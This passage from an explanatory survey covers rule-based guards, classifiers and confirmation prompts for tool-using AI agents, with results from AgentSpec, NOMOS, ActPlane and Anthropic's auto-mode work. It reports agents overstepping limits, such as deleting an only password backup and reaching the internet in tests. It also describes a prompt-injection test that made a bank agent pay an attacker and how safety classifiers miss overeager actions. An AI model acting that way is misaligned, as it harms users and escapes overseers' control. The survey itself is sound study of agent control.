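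Like a safety property, the rule links a condition to an action, but its condition is a small program instead of an interval. A designer has to write that program, and writing `is_to_family_member` requires a list of the family's accounts. If the list contains only names, the employee called Bob will pass the check because he shares a name with a family member.

### AgentSpec's results with hand-written rules

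Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave the first, which writes and runs code, 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without the two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault in question, which matches the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. They then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

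Of the 31 programs that the rules missed, 22 had side-channel vulnerabilities, meaning they could leak secrets indirectly, for example through their running time. A condition that checks for the name of a sensitive file is probably much easier to write than one that recognises such a leak.

The second agent plans household tasks for a robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The third agent drives a simulated car, and with six rules it obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

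For the code agent, the researchers wrote their rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. The results therefore show that designers can write good rules for dangers that somebody has already described. They provide little evidence about unsafe situations that no rule covers, which were the problem with the hand-written rules for the TurtleBot3.

### Rules written by a language model

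Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the code and household agents, they showed it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest.

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | flagged about 91% of risky programs | flagged 87% |
| Household robot | prevented all hazardous tasks | stopped 96% of risky cases |
| Car | kept the law in 8 of 8 scenarios | kept the law in 5 of 8 |

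What the 96% measures is uncertain. Wang and colleagues call it both the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and the rules' precision, which normally means the share of blocked actions that were unsafe. They also report a recall of 71%, which normally means that the rules caught 71% of unsafe actions. If so, o1's rules missed 29% of the hazards, not the 4% that the first description implies.

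Some of o1's rules were too narrow. Its rules for protecting critical configuration files sometimes covered only the files named in its examples. Other rules were too broad. To prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Wang and colleagues recommend stating the requirements more precisely, which means the designer again has to do much of the work.

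Language models have improved since o1, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, reports better results. It starts with policies for customer service agents, such as an airline's rule that passengers can't change basic-economy bookings. A fairly small language model turns the policies into candidate rules. An ordinary program then compares each candidate with the list of tools and the inputs they accept, and repairs or rejects faulty rules.

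This second step matters because 37% of the candidates for the airline and 13% of those for a retailer had structural faults. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. A human employee would understand that logging in is an exception. Larger models made similar mistakes, so Yu and colleagues conclude that a better model still needs checks.

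Among the airline agent's calls that changed something, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without the rules to 2.6% with them, or 3 calls out of 116. For the retail agent, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without the rules. The model's rules were not significantly worse than 16 hand-written ones, but the test was too small to show that the two sets were equally good.

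The starting figure of 66.3% depends on how one reads the airline's policy, which requires the user to confirm changes. Under a more permissive reading that lets the user confirm a batch of changes at once, the figure is 36.8%. A written policy can therefore still need someone to interpret it.

### From spending limits to "stay within the task"

Some rules are as exact as any in this field. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. If s is the amount already sent today, v is the new transfer and c is the limit, the program permits the transfer only when

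s + v ≤ c

If total transfers are limited to $500, the program allows transfers of $300 and $150 but blocks a further $100, which would bring the total to $550. A rule that applied the limit to each transfer separately would permit all three. Rules about protected files and allowed addresses are even simpler, because the program only has to compare a name with a list.

Designers can write these rules while knowing very little about the dynamics. Enforcing a spending limit requires only a record of past transfers, because the transfer itself is the harm, whereas a shield needs a model of where each action can lead.

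An exact rule can still forbid the right action. In a simulated bank, one of the rules in NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. The researchers hid instructions in the text the agent read, telling it to send money to an attacker. The agent sent the money in 46.5% of cases without the rules and in none with them. But the rule also stopped it from paying a bill if the account number appeared only in the bill, and its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In 8 of 288 attacks, the rule allowed a payment to a known recipient for whom the user had not intended it.

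In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how common easy rules are. They collected the agent instructions from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies. About 17% concern reasoning, communication or style, such as "always explain your reasoning", and can't be checked from files and commands. The table shows what a designer needs to turn the other 1,127 into working rules.

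| Knowledge needed beyond the text | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.4% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Facts about the project | 64.2% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |
| Facts about the current task | 9.4% | "Do not update dependencies without approval." |

The first example forbids sending changes straight to the main version of the code, and a program can check it as written. For the second, the designer must find out which command runs the tests, but only once per project. Checking the third requires information about whether the user has approved this particular update. Only about 22% of the 1,361 policies contain everything a program needs to check them. Many of the policies concern good programming practice more than safety, so the share may be different for a bank or a hospital. A language model sorted the policies, although people checked a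 sample of 100 statements.

"Stay within the task you were given" is harder to specify than any of these rules. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the request authorises "explicitly or implicitly" and it changes something or reads sensitive data. The definition is precise, but nobody has a list of what a request implicitly authorises. In one of the paper's tests, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup with the only copy of some passwords. Three of four commercial or open-source agents deleted the backup.

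Agents overstep less often when users state what the agent is allowed to do. In 76 tasks tested by Qu and colleagues, an agent never overstepped when the request included this statement, but overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when the researchers removed it. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points, in a broader set of tasks that also varied in other ways. Across products and models, the rate of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and it was lowest for the product that asks before continuing. However, the researchers note that users rarely list what is off-limits, and that their test works only where someone can list the boundaries beforehand.

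Designers who can't list the boundaries can have a language model judge each action. *Sapien* (2026) describes a rule language that passes conditions in ordinary English to a language-model classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that combines a fixed list of harmless tools, which are always permitted, with a language-model classifier that checks other actions against more than 20 blocking rules and what the user has asked for. Anthropic says of its filter for overly broad permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

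A classifier can block safe actions and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's quick first check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager ones. Adding a slower second check reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The overeager set contained only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Ray proves that the information available to a classifier sets a minimum false-alarm rate for each miss rate, so adjusting the classifier can't reduce both rates beyond that limit.

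### Confirmation and configuration

The AgentSpec rule about Bob avoids this problem by asking the user, but users are often poor judges too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of such requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Still, the decline suggests that designers should require confirmation only for rare and serious actions.

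A well-written rule also has no effect if the software does not enforce it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported agents acting outside their intended limits during tests or internal use. Anthropic attributed the internet access in three of its incidents to a misconfigured test environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner was behind it. The environment therefore did not enforce the boundary people intended.

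A program can also enforce a bad rule perfectly. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for checking tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a missing exception leads to a wrong decision every time.

### Finding missing rules in logs and sandboxes

Missing rules should still be easier to find in tool-using agents than in a car or a clinic. A company can log every action and run a new rule on the old logs. Qu and colleagues store enough information about each run to do this without running the agent again. Checking a condition in AgentSpec takes about 3 milliseconds for code agents, so checking one against a million logged actions would take less than an hour. A crash like Cruise's may recur only after many millions of miles, and nobody can replay that much driving so quickly.

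Designers can also make many digital actions reversible, whereas a hospital can't undo giving a patient the wrong dose. They can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes don't affect real systems. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, lets a programmer undo a bad edit. After seeing failures in internal use, OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

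During development, Yu and colleagues replayed old logs of runs in which the agent had completed its task without any rules. They found that one rule was too strict because it would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to. BCOOLER's designers found excessive limits in a similar way.

Missing rules are harder to find from logs, because the log must contain the harmful action and somebody must recognise it. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It says that its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a more active approach, in which a program works systematically through sequences of tool calls and finds unsafe patterns that existing tests leave out. A compact set of rules lowered agents' success on harmless tasks by 4 to 8 percentage points.

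Logs can't undo a payment or make a leaked document secret again. Ray shows that this irreversibility limits which rules a program can enforce in advance. For example, a program can't ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it must allow or block the payment before it is clear whether the confirmation will come. Old logs also don't show how an agent will react to a new rule. If the program blocks one action, the agent may choose a safe alternative or another harmful action that no rule covers. To find out, the designer has to run the agent again with the rule in place, preferably in a sandbox whose configuration someone has checked.
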